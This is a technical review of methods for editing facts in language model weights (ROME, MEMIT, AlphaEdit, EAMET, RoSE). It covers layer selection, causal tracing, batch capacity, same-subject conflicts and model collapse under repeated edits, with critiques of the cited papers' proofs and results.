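The search also doesn't require the new vector to resemble the one the model would have produced if it had learned the fact in training. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) looked at which words GPT-2 XL favoured at each of its 48 layers when completing "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, a first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. This is a single case, but it is what one would expect from a search that rewards only the final output.

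One vector can also be insufficient to produce a long answer. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that however well the formula writes the target vector into the weights, an edit can succeed only if that vector makes the model produce the desired text. It found that existing methods struggled with answers of more than about 100 tokens, and with code or mathematical derivations, to which the unedited model assigned very low probability. *AnyEdit* splits the answer into chunks and finds a separate vector at the end of each chunk to produce the next one. This raised accuracy by an average of 21.5% over the best earlier methods, but each later edit takes effect only if the model has already produced the preceding chunks.

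### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT runs its search once, at the last of several consecutive layers. It looks for a vector $z$ to replace $h^L$, the state of the residual stream after layer $L$ at the subject's last token. In GPT-J, the layers are 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues then work upwards from the lowest layer $l$, asking each to supply

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}.$$

The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which is meant to close the rest. If each edit achieved exactly its intended share, all six layers would contribute equally. Meng and colleagues chose this scheme because smaller changes to each matrix tend to make edits more robust.

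The method measures the gap again after each layer, so later layers can make up for earlier shortfalls. MEMIT edits five layers in GPT-2 XL, and at the usual settings a layer achieves 24% of its assigned share for an average key. If each of the five achieved only that much, and the layers between passed the changes on unaltered, the edit would close about 45% of the gap.

However, the layers in between alter any change that passes through them. A vector added at layer 4 goes through four more layers of attention and feed-forward blocks before it reaches layer 8, so the best change at layer 4 need not point in the same direction as the best change at layer 8. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* by inserting the vectors directly, without editing any weights. They added each layer's share of the residual on its own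 and recorded how much the new answer's probability rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1.0, but the first layer's raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models tested. When they instead searched for a separate vector at each layer, the increase was nearly 1.0 at every layer.

That comparison is harsher than it looks, because MEMIT never expects a sixth of the change to achieve the whole edit. The bound that Li and colleagues prove has the same weakness. Let $R_l^*$ be the residuals found by a separate search at layer $l$, and $R_L$ those found at the last layer. The difference between what layer $l$ would need to carry out the edit alone and what it receives is

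$$R_l^* - \frac{R_L}{L-l+1} = (R_l^* - R_L) + \frac{L-l}{L-l+1}\,R_L.$$

The bracket on the right is a real error from using one layer's vector at another, and Li and colleagues found that it grows with the distance between the layers. The last term is the part of the change that MEMIT leaves to other layers. Their claim that the bound rises with the number of past edits doesn't follow from the formula, because the keys of past edits enter through a matrix inverse, which tends to make the update smaller. Their direct measurement of the error, which did increase, supports the claim better.

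A stronger argument for changing the scheme is that most of the layers turn out to be unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran a new search at each layer after editing the ones below, and counted the gradient steps needed. In Llama 3 the averages were 25.0, 11.1, 0.6, 0 and 0, so the first two layers accounted for nearly all the steps. Their method, BLUE, therefore edits only the first and last layers of the range, with a separate search for each.

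After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% and its locality from 51.6% to 83.8%. AlphaEdit gained much less, with efficacy rising from 98.9% to 99.9% and locality from 67.9% to 75.2%, and its results on GPT-J hardly changed. Li and colleagues took the figures for the original methods from the AlphaEdit paper, so some of the difference could come from the set-up, but that is unlikely to explain an improvement as large as MEMIT's on Llama 3.

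### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every internal state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model no longer gives that answer. In the third run, the experimenter adds the same noise but restores one saved state, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information about the fact.

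Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the subject's last token. They placed ROME's edits at layer 18, the centre of the feed-forward effect.

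Causal tracing reports a single layer but locates facts only approximately. To measure the feed-forward blocks, the experimenters restored ten neighbouring layers at once and attributed the effect to the middle one. The layer identified also varies with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

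### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

Tracing results barely help predict which layer is best for editing a fact in GPT-J, even though tracing is meant to show where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model gave correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits within that range still changed them.

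One weakness in this result is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of that one layer. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL. They then tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and used fine-tuning and MEMIT as well as ROME, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

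The search for the target vector probably explains this. It fits a vector to whichever layer the user picks, accounting for how the later layers will process it, so an edit can override a fact from a layer that played little part in recalling it. The separate searches by Li and colleagues support this explanation, since they reached nearly full probability at every layer they tried. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

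The finding removes the justification for using tracing to choose a layer. It also means that a successful edit is not evidence that the edited layer held the fact, although many interpretability studies have treated it that way. The finding does not show that tracing misidentifies where information flows, and it does not undermine choosing the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple facts and models of at most six billion parameters, so the result might not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

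### Other ways to choose a layer

Later papers differ on whether each fact needs its own layer. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló et al., 2026) selects layers separately for every edit. It uses a statistical measure of dependence to find layers whose activations are closely related to the model's final output but only weakly to its input. In Llama 3, this mostly picked late layers, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit use layers 4 to 8. After 1,000 sequential ZsRE edits, layer selection raised the average of efficacy, generalisation and locality from 0.76 to 0.88, mostly by improving generalisation.

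That comparison changed two things at once, since the layers became both specific to each edit and much later in the network. LOKI also trains the weights by gradient descent, projecting each step to protect existing knowledge, instead of using a closed-form solution, so the best layers for it may not be the best for ROME or MEMIT. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule, editing the layer that responds most strongly to the fact and the two layers next to it.

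Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, found that editing all facts at one well-chosen layer usually works almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. They tried every layer for every fact using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. On ZsRE, the best single layer scored 96.7% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 96.9% when using the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where GPT-2 XL scored 82.6% with the single layer and 89.0% with the best layer for each fact. The single layer still did better than the layer chosen by causal tracing, which scored 68.9%.

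The ideal choice in this experiment requires trying every layer and keeping the best result, so no user could make it in advance. The possible gain from choosing a layer for each fact is therefore small for R-ROME, at least when measured by success on the edit prompt. Datta and colleagues judged layers only by that measure, whereas LOKI's largest gain was on reworded prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

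### Why the key cannot depend on later words

Causal tracing also motivated reading the key at the last token of the subject's name, where attention has already combined the name's tokens. The last token is not always the decisive one, though. For "Mitsubishi Electric", Meng and colleagues found that "Mitsubishi" was the important word.

In language models of this kind, attention at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The key at "Tower" therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, and the edited matrix returns the same new value there for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is not located in". No choice of weights in that matrix can make its output at "Tower" depend on a later word. The model can still answer the two prompts differently, because its computation at later tokens combines the new value with the words that follow "Tower".

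Words before the subject's name affect the key, so ROME averages the key over 20 short generated texts that end with that name. Without these texts, ROME's summary score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding longer texts made almost no difference.

### Results on newer architectures

Most of these choices come from work on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* applied AlphaEdit's published code to five models the original paper had not covered, making 2,000 edits to each in batches of 100. CounterFact scores here use the comparison rule, and ZsRE scores use the model's top output.

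| Model | CounterFact efficacy, before → after | CounterFact locality, before → after | ZsRE efficacy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7% → 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% | 40.9% → 96.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% → 97.5% | 87.1% → 66.5% | 32.7% → 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% → 91.7% | 85.1% → 60.0% | 29.9% → 88.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8% → 45.3% | 86.1% → 55.2% | 10.9% → 0.4% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4% → 48.9% | 54.5% → 49.7% | 2.2% → 0.0% |

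The edits probably damaged Gemma-2 badly, because both CounterFact scores moved towards 50%, the level of random choice, and ZsRE efficacy fell almost to zero. Its 45% therefore does not mean that almost half of the edits worked. Phi-3 was already near 50% before any edits, and in the study it gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probabilities where one was clearly correct. A working language model should not do that, so a fault in loading or scoring the model seems likely, and the result is weak evidence about whether Phi-3 can be edited.

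The study attributes the Gemma-2 result to a normalisation step after the feed-forward block, which rescales the block's output before it is added to the residual stream. AlphaEdit assumes that a change to the output reaches the residual stream unaltered. The study's explanation is plausible but untested, and such a step can't rule out closed-form editing altogether, because Gemma 3 has the same kind of step and Datta and colleagues reached 97.6% on ZsRE with R-ROME in its 12-billion-parameter version. R-ROME may work better because its search replaces the block's output before the normalisation and so accounts for the rescaling.

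The study suggests that Phi-3's fused matrices, which store two of the layer's matrices as one, may have interfered with finding the right key. But fusing changes only how the weights are stored, not what the layer computes, so it could break the editing code without showing any limit of the method.

The study also found faults in its own evaluation. Gemma's tokenizer added a start-of-text marker to each answer, so the code read probabilities at the wrong position and the first results were close to zero. The 45% is the corrected figure. Another fault, in the published code's text generator, garbled the output for prompts of unequal length. Replacing the generator improved the text from unedited models, but text from edited models remained incoherent even where the probability-based scores were high. It remained unclear whether the cause was another fault in the code or damage from the edits.

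## Writing many facts at once

A single least-squares solution can write thousands of facts into a matrix if their keys differ enough. The width of the matrix limits how many edits can be exact, but similar keys cause problems well before a batch reaches that limit.

### How many keys one matrix can fit

If each key has $m$ entries, a matrix can return freely chosen values for at most $m$ keys, and those keys must be linearly independent. Each row of the update $\Delta$ contains $m$ adjustable numbers, and each edit imposes one equation on each row. With more than $m$ edits, some keys must be linear combinations of others. If one key is the sum of two others, any matrix returns the sum of those two keys' values for it, so the editor cannot choose its value independently.

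Here $m$ is the width of the feed-forward block, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J. Liu and colleagues note that it is 14,336 in Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit can use somewhat fewer than $m$ directions, because its projector removes the others.

Beyond the limit, least squares has to compromise. In all the methods that share the general formula with penalty matrix $M$, the change that edit $i$ receives is a mixture of all the residuals:

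$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^T\left(M + K_1 K_1^T\right)^{-1} k_i.$$

*EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for the case without $M$. An exact edit for arbitrary residuals needs $\beta_{ii} = 1$ and every other weight in the sum to be zero. But the self-weights $\beta_{ii}$ in a batch sum to at most $m$, so $N$ edits receive on average at most $m/N$ of their own residuals. This ceiling is 96% for 15,000 edits to one matrix of Llama 3 and 64% for 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. Slightly exceeding $m$ edits therefore lowers the ceiling on the average only slightly.

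### Why similar keys cause trouble earlier

Two keys can be linearly independent and still be almost the same. For example, two keys of length one with a cosine of 0.99 are only $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$ apart. To give them different residuals $r_1$ and $r_2$, the update must satisfy $\Delta(k_1 - k_2) = r_1 - r_2$, so the norm of $\Delta$ must be at least about seven times the length of $r_1 - r_2$. The update also stretches any other input's variation along $k_1 - k_2$ by the same factor.

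A method that penalises large changes avoids such weights by giving up part of the edit. With a penalty of 0.1 times the identity matrix, each of the two facts receives 52% of its own residual and 43% of the other's. The penalty removes most of the difference between the two edits but barely affects what they have in common. If their keys were perpendicular, each fact would receive 91% of its own residual and none of the other's.

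### Tests with 10,000 edits

The MEMIT paper first showed that batch editing could work for 10,000 facts at once. After that many CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edit prompts and 88.6% of reworded ones. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. Under the stricter rule used for ZsRE, which requires the new answer to be the model's top output, the success rate on edit prompts was still 96.7%.

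Dai and colleagues repeated the test on six newer models with a stricter rule for CounterFact. The new answer had to be the top output, and they placed ten different five-token prefixes before each prompt. The table gives efficacy after one batch of 10,000 edits, with models ordered by the width in their published configurations.

| Model | Width of the edited matrix | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | EAMET |
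|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 11,008 | 25.0% | 0.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11,008 | 62.1% | 22.5% | 89.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13,824 | 48.0% | 3.0% | 92.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14,336 | 93.8% | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 18,176 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 90.1% | 83.2% | 90.5% |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worst on the three narrowest models, as the counting argument would suggest, but width can't be the whole explanation. MEMIT scored almost twice as high on LLaMA3-8B as on LLaMA2-13B, although the two models have nearly the same width. EAMET, a modified version of MEMIT, reached about 90% on the narrow models, so their matrices had room for the edits. And in LLaMA2-7B, even without prefixes, MEMIT's efficacy fell from 98.5% with 200 edits to 86.8% with 1,000, which is less than a tenth of the width.

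Efficacy also did not drop sharply at the limit. MEMIT still scored 87.6% on LLaMA3-8B after 15,000 edits, more than the model's width. On Qwen2.5-7B, which was still below its limit, the score fell further, to 77.5%. MEMIT's changes to later layers can correct part of the error left by earlier ones, which probably makes the decline at the limit more gradual.

Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similarly gradual decline as batches grew. They edited Qwen3-8B by solving MEMIT's objective separately for each layer. The edited model gave the new answer as its top output (efficacy) for 97.6% of CounterFact edits in a batch of 2,000 and 91.3% in a batch of 10,000. Generalisation fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. On ZsRE, efficacy fell from 94.5% to 90.9%. Efficacy for 10,000 CounterFact edits was similar, at 92.1%, when changes were spread over several layers in MEMIT's usual way.

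Locality was low in these tests, at 10.8% for 2,000 edits and 8.8% for 10,000, mostly because of the test itself. In a comparison on Llama 3, Liu and colleagues included SERAC, which stores edits outside the model. SERAC applied none of the 10,000 edits, so its locality of 21.6% is roughly what the unedited model would score. An AlphaEdit solution designed to match one large batch had a locality of 20.8% and an efficacy of 92.5%.

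That efficacy is far above the 59.0% that Dai and colleagues report for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. The two tests differed in model version, prompts and how they divided the edit among layers, so AlphaEdit's poor scores in the table are weak evidence that its projection leaves too little room for large batches.

### Fitting the targets to the keys

EAMET keeps MEMIT's formula but changes the search for the target vectors. It optimises the vectors one fact at a time and adds two penalties to the loss, both of which push the cosines between the new residual and earlier residuals towards the cosines between the corresponding keys. Facts with similar keys then get similar residuals, so mixing them does less harm. This works because many different vectors can make the model give the same answer, so EAMET can choose ones that the matrix can store together.

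EAMET improves on MEMIT by 64 percentage points on LLaMA2-7B, but by only 0.1 points on LLaMA3-8B and 0.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. With 15,000 edits to Falcon-7B, it raised efficacy from 84.6% to 89.6% but lowered locality from 75.5% to 68.4%. With 10,000 edits, generalisation remained between 60% and 64% on all six models, so more than a third of reworded prompts still failed.

Dai and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier methods to "embedding misalignment", which measures how much the pattern of similarities among residuals differs from the pattern among keys. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for their method. In LLaMA2-7B, total misalignment rose from 79 at 200 edits to 554 at 1,000, but mostly because the total adds up more edits. The average per edit rose only from 0.40 to 0.55. At 1,000 edits, DeepSeek-7B had a slightly higher total of 562 but scored 97.8%,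 compared with 86.8% for LLaMA2-7B. At 10,000 edits, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest misalignment of the four models measured, yet MEMIT worked well on it.

The theorem behind the explanation doesn't settle the matter either. It bounds the error of each edit by a sum that includes $|\beta_{ii}|\,\lVert r_i \rVert$. A perfect edit has $\beta_{ii} = 1$ and zero error, but the bound is still at least as large as the whole residual. The theorem also omits the preservation term, which penalizes separating similar keys. Without that term, linearly independent keys would not mix at all, so in batches much smaller than the width, the mixing must come mainly from it.

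### Several facts about one subject

Two facts about the same subject are the extreme case of similar keys, because they share a single key. If a batch contains $n$ facts with the same key $k$ and no other edits interfere, MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{n s}{\lambda + n s}\,\bar r, \qquad s = k^T C^{-1} k,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $n$ residuals. Each fact gets at most $1/n$ of its own residual, and the rest of the change comes from the other facts. If the edits come one after another, ROME's exact constraint makes the last target replace the earlier ones.

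CounterFact hardly tests multiple edits to the same subject, because it averages only 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S2RKE, a benchmark built to fill this gap, with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 each. In the paper's illustration, one edit moves a basketball player called James from the Lakers to the Warriors, and another changes his citizenship from American to English. The edited model gets the citizenship right but gives his team as Phoenix instead of the Warriors.

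In a pilot test with MEMIT on GPT-J, Duan and colleagues kept the total number of edits fixed and varied the number per subject. As that number rose from one to three, efficacy and generalisation fell. Locality and the model's general fluency stayed the same, so the failure is a conflict between edits to the same subject.

They then made sequences of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. This happened with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT). It did not happen with fine-tuning or MEND, but their edits were less successful to begin with, so later edits had less to destroy.

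### One vector for several facts

*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) resolves the conflict between edits that share a subject by searching for a single target vector that makes each new answer probable after its own prompt. Because later layers combine this vector with the rest of the prompt, it can lead to "Warriors" after one prompt and "England" after another. In larger same-subject batches, MEMIT's success rate fell to about 50%, while MEMIT-Merge's stayed above 90%.

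EAMET reaches a similar result less directly. Two facts with the same key have a key cosine of one, so EAMET's penalties push their residuals towards the same direction. In a batch of 10,000 ZsRE edits, where some subjects appear several times, EAMET's efficacy stayed stable as the number of facts per subject rose, while other methods' efficacy clearly declined. *AlphaEdit+* (2026) also changes the target values by smoothing those of inconsistent edits, and it loosens AlphaEdit's projection where new facts conflict with preserved ones.

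A merged vector is more fragile than one made for a single fact. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited facts from S2RKE as plain statements and then asked about them as instructions, such as a request for a short answer to a question. In Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2% on the original statements but 75.5% on the instructions. The table gives instruction scores on two models for methods including RoSE, which the paper introduces.

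| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B, locality | Llama-3.1-8B, efficacy | Llama-3.1-8B, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.0% | 64.3% | 22.4% | 65.3% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 63.6% | 35.9% | 65.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 65.2% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 63.8% | 75.1% | 65.2% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

To see why, Liu, Si and colleagues measured how much random noise they could add to the target vectors before the model stopped reliably giving the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the noise limit averaged 92.9 in length for a single fact's vector and 23.3 for a merged vector. When a question replaced the statement, the keys remained similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, but the edit's contribution changed by 26.1 on average, more than the average limit for a merged vector.

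They attribute this to the key covariance $C$. Weighting by $C$ concentrates an edit in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so a small change in the key along such a direction can cause a large change in the value. RoSE therefore replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, which lowered the average change from 26.1 to 17.4. It also averages gradients over eight phrasings of each fact when searching for the vector.

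The measured drop is real evidence, but the accompanying proof contradicts itself. Let $\delta$ be the change in the key. The proof assumes that $K_1^T C^{-1}\delta \approx 0$, in order to drop a correction term. The same assumption makes the entire change in the value vanish, because

$$\Delta\,\delta = R\left(I + K_1^T C^{-1} K_1\right)^{-1} K_1^T C^{-1}\delta \approx 0.$$

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from that of its strength, since swapping $C$ for the identity alters both. On Llama-3.1-8B, the swap lowered the average change only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the 1.7 that a merged vector could tolerate. Even so, removing either of RoSE's two modifications reduced its scores, and each modification alone still beat MEMIT-Merge. Weighting by $C$ probably hurts same-subject edits, though the proof doesn't show why.

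The claim that $C$ is unnecessary goes further than the evidence. Liu, Si and colleagues found that keys for different subjects were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, and that removing $C$ barely reduced locality. But $C$ protects the keys of all tokens in ordinary text, and a locality test on unrelated facts covers only a small part of those keys.

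Some subjects also have keys that are far from perpendicular. The cosine between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" was about 0.5. After an edit with either RoSE or MEMIT-Merge stating that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, the model also attributed the release of the iPhone 11 to him. Keeping $C$ did not prevent this error, so the weighting does not reliably separate subjects this similar.

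### How far overlapping keys explain the failures

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that overlap between keys is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. They measure overlap by $p(k_i, k_j)$, the fraction of a ROME edit's residual at key $k_i$ that the edit also adds at another key $k_j$. After $n$ edits, the total change at $k_j$ is the sum of the edits' residuals, each multiplied by its fraction. The fraction is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after "whitening", a rescaling by $C^{-1/2}$ that makes all directions equally common in ordinary text.

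Perfectly isolated edits would therefore require every piece of knowledge to have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and a matrix has only $m$ such directions. Networks instead store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular, which is called "superposition". Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for all pairs among 128 CounterFact facts in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models, and found overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Larger models had less overlap.

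This account correctly predicts which facts interfere. When two facts share a subject, $p$ is one, so the later edit changes the earlier fact's value by the later edit's full residual, which matches what Duan and colleagues found. Subjects with similar names interfere the next most, as in the iPhone example. Small overlaps also add up across many edits. In GPT-J, an edit to an average key adds about $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 1/128, of its residual to the value of a typical ordinary key. If the residuals point in unrelated directions, 10,000 such exact edits would together change a typical value by about 78% of the length of one residual.

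The total interference grows with the square root of the number of edits, because contributions in unrelated directions partly cancel. Hu and colleagues measured overlaps that average zero, which doesn't fit their claim that interference accumulates linearly. Linear growth would require the contributions to keep pointing the same way.

The account also does not predict the gap that Liu and colleagues found between batch and sequential editing. The facts' original keys overlap equally in both cases, so overlap alone can't cause the collapse. Batch editing corrects for overlaps among the new keys and computes every residual from the original weights. But the repeated edits that Hu and colleagues analyse use the same $C$ at every step and ignore the keys of earlier edits.

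## Why repeated edits make a model collapse

An inconsistency in ROME's original code can make a model collapse after a single edit. Even with correct code, damage from sequential edits builds up over hundreds or thousands of steps and can also make the model collapse.

### Collapse after a single edit

ROME's formula divides by $s = k^T C^{-1} k$, which is large for the key of a typical subject. The original code, however, computes the key in two ways. It takes the direction of the update from the key $\bar k$ averaged over generated texts, but for the residual and the denominator it uses the key $k'$ from the bare prompt:

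$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk')\,\bar k^T C^{-1}}{\bar k^T C^{-1} k'}.$$

For most subjects the two keys are so similar that the difference doesn't matter, but they differ greatly when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text has no earlier words for attention to draw on, and its internal vector is quite unlike the one the same word gets later in a text. The denominator is then the overlap between two dissimilar vectors, which can be close to zero and make the update enormous.

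In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, suppose that $\bar k = (1, 1)$ and $k' = (1, 0)$. The denominator is 0.01, so the update is $r$ times $(1, 100)$, and the disturbance is $10{,}100\,\lVert r \rVert^2$. The disturbance would be $0.99\,\lVert r \rVert^2$ if the formula used only $(1, 1)$ and $100\,\lVert r \rVert^2$ if it used only $(1, 0)$, so most of the damage comes from mixing the two keys.

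Benz and colleagues reproduced the failure in GPT-2 XL with edits that earlier studies had not used. Two edits did no damage. One made the model complete "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" with "Australia", and the other made it complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris". "Sri Lanka" opens its prompt but has more than one token, and "Germany" is a single token in the middle of its prompt. A third edit placed China in Antarctica, using a prompt that began with the single token "China". The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose about 50-fold, meaning that the probability it gave to the actual next token fell, on average, to roughly a fiftieth of what it had been. The denominator and the norm of the update, both normally around 10, were each off by three orders of magnitude.

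*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) fixes the fault by using the averaged key throughout. When Benz and colleagues repeated the China edit with this version, R-ROME, every measure returned to its normal range. A small drawback is that the edit now reaches its target at the averaged key, but not necessarily at the bare one. In the example above, the repaired update would apply only 1% of the residual at $k'$, so the new fact might not appear when the prompt begins with the subject.

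This kind of collapse comes from a coding fault, not from a limit of closed-form editing. It still affects how to interpret older results, because a long sequence of edits made with the original code will probably include a few such subjects, and one of them can ruin a model sooner than gradual damage would.

### Gradual damage and sudden failure

In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found that sequentially edited models gradually lost earlier edits and general skills, then lost nearly everything at once.

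In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. After each round, they tested the model on the edited facts and on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Performance on both held steady in the early rounds, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20, so an experiment that stopped at 1,000 edits would have missed the decline.

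The most visible change inside a collapsing model is that its edited weights grow. Researchers usually measure this growth with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Zhang and colleagues recorded this norm and the sum of the entries' absolute values for one layer of GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits.

| Edits | Frobenius norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
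| 0 | 105.5 | 0.69 million |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 1.37 million |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 1.75 million |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 2.29 million |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 2.51 million |
| 10,000 | 20,947 | 3.92 million |

The Frobenius norm rose almost 200-fold over 10,000 edits, but the sum of absolute values rose less than sixfold. If every entry had grown by the same factor, the two measures would have risen equally. The Frobenius norm gives much more weight to large entries, so most of the growth must be in a small share of the matrix's entries. Most of the proportional growth came in the first 2,000 edits, which raised the norm to 53 times its original size. It grew less than fourfold over the next 8,000.

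Liu and colleagues recorded the norm after every edit and found that it rises unevenly, with large swings, especially in GPT-J. It can drop sharply from one edit to the next. Measuring it only every few hundred edits shows the trend but can miss these swings.

### How edits enlarge one another

Why would a method that minimises side effects make its matrix so much larger? Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the growth to a feedback loop between the weights and the target vectors. Their analysis replaces $C$ with the identity matrix for simplicity. An exact edit then replaces the part of the matrix that responds to the key $k$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $k$ alone. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm changes by the difference between the new part and the old one:

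$$\lVert W_n \rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\text{new}} \rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{\lVert k \rVert^2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ is the target vector and $v_{\text{old}}$ is the value the current weights return. The matrix grows whenever the target is longer than the value it replaces.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured both lengths at several points in a sequence of edits. The squared length of each rose roughly in a straight line with the squared norm of the matrix, but the line for the targets was steeper. If the slopes are $a_{\text{new}}$ and $a_{\text{old}}$, and $q$ is the average of $1/\lVert k \rVert^2$, each edit multiplies the squared norm by about

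$$1 + q\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}),$$

leaving out a constant term. This factor is greater than one, so the norm grows exponentially. During MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise in nearly a straight line. The GPT-J figures from Zhang and colleagues don't follow an exponential curve all the way to 10,000 edits, so the formula probably describes the run-up to collapse and not what happens to a model that is already broken.

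The steeper slope comes from measurement, not from the analysis. A likely reason for it is that later layers normalise the residual stream before using it. Once earlier edits have enlarged the vectors in the stream, a new fact needs a longer vector to have the same influence on the answer, and the search for the target vector will find one.

Limiting the size of each weight change doesn't necessarily break this loop. Each target can still be slightly longer than the one before, and nothing brings the vector that the edit finally writes back to a fixed length.

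### Three bounds on the growth

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu et al.) compares how fast the norm can grow in the worst case under three ways of making edits one at a time. Plain MEMIT ignores earlier edits. Methods such as AlphaEdit add a penalty for changing the values at earlier keys. A batch-equivalent method chooses each update so that the weights always equal the batch solution for all the edits so far.

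Their proofs assume that no key is longer than $a$ and no residual is longer than $b$. Let $G = K_0 K_0^T$ be the penalty from the preserved keys, and let $g$ be its smallest eigenvalue. A method that ignores earlier edits adds $r k^T (G + k k^T)^{-1}$ at each step. This update is small when the key is short, because the key multiplies it, and also when the key is long, because $k k^T$ sits inside the inverse. With $z = G^{-1/2}k$, the norm of the update is at most

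$$\frac{b}{\sqrt g}\cdot\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{1 + \lVert z \rVert^2} \le \frac{b}{2\sqrt g}.$$

After $t$ edits the norm can have grown by $t$ times this amount.

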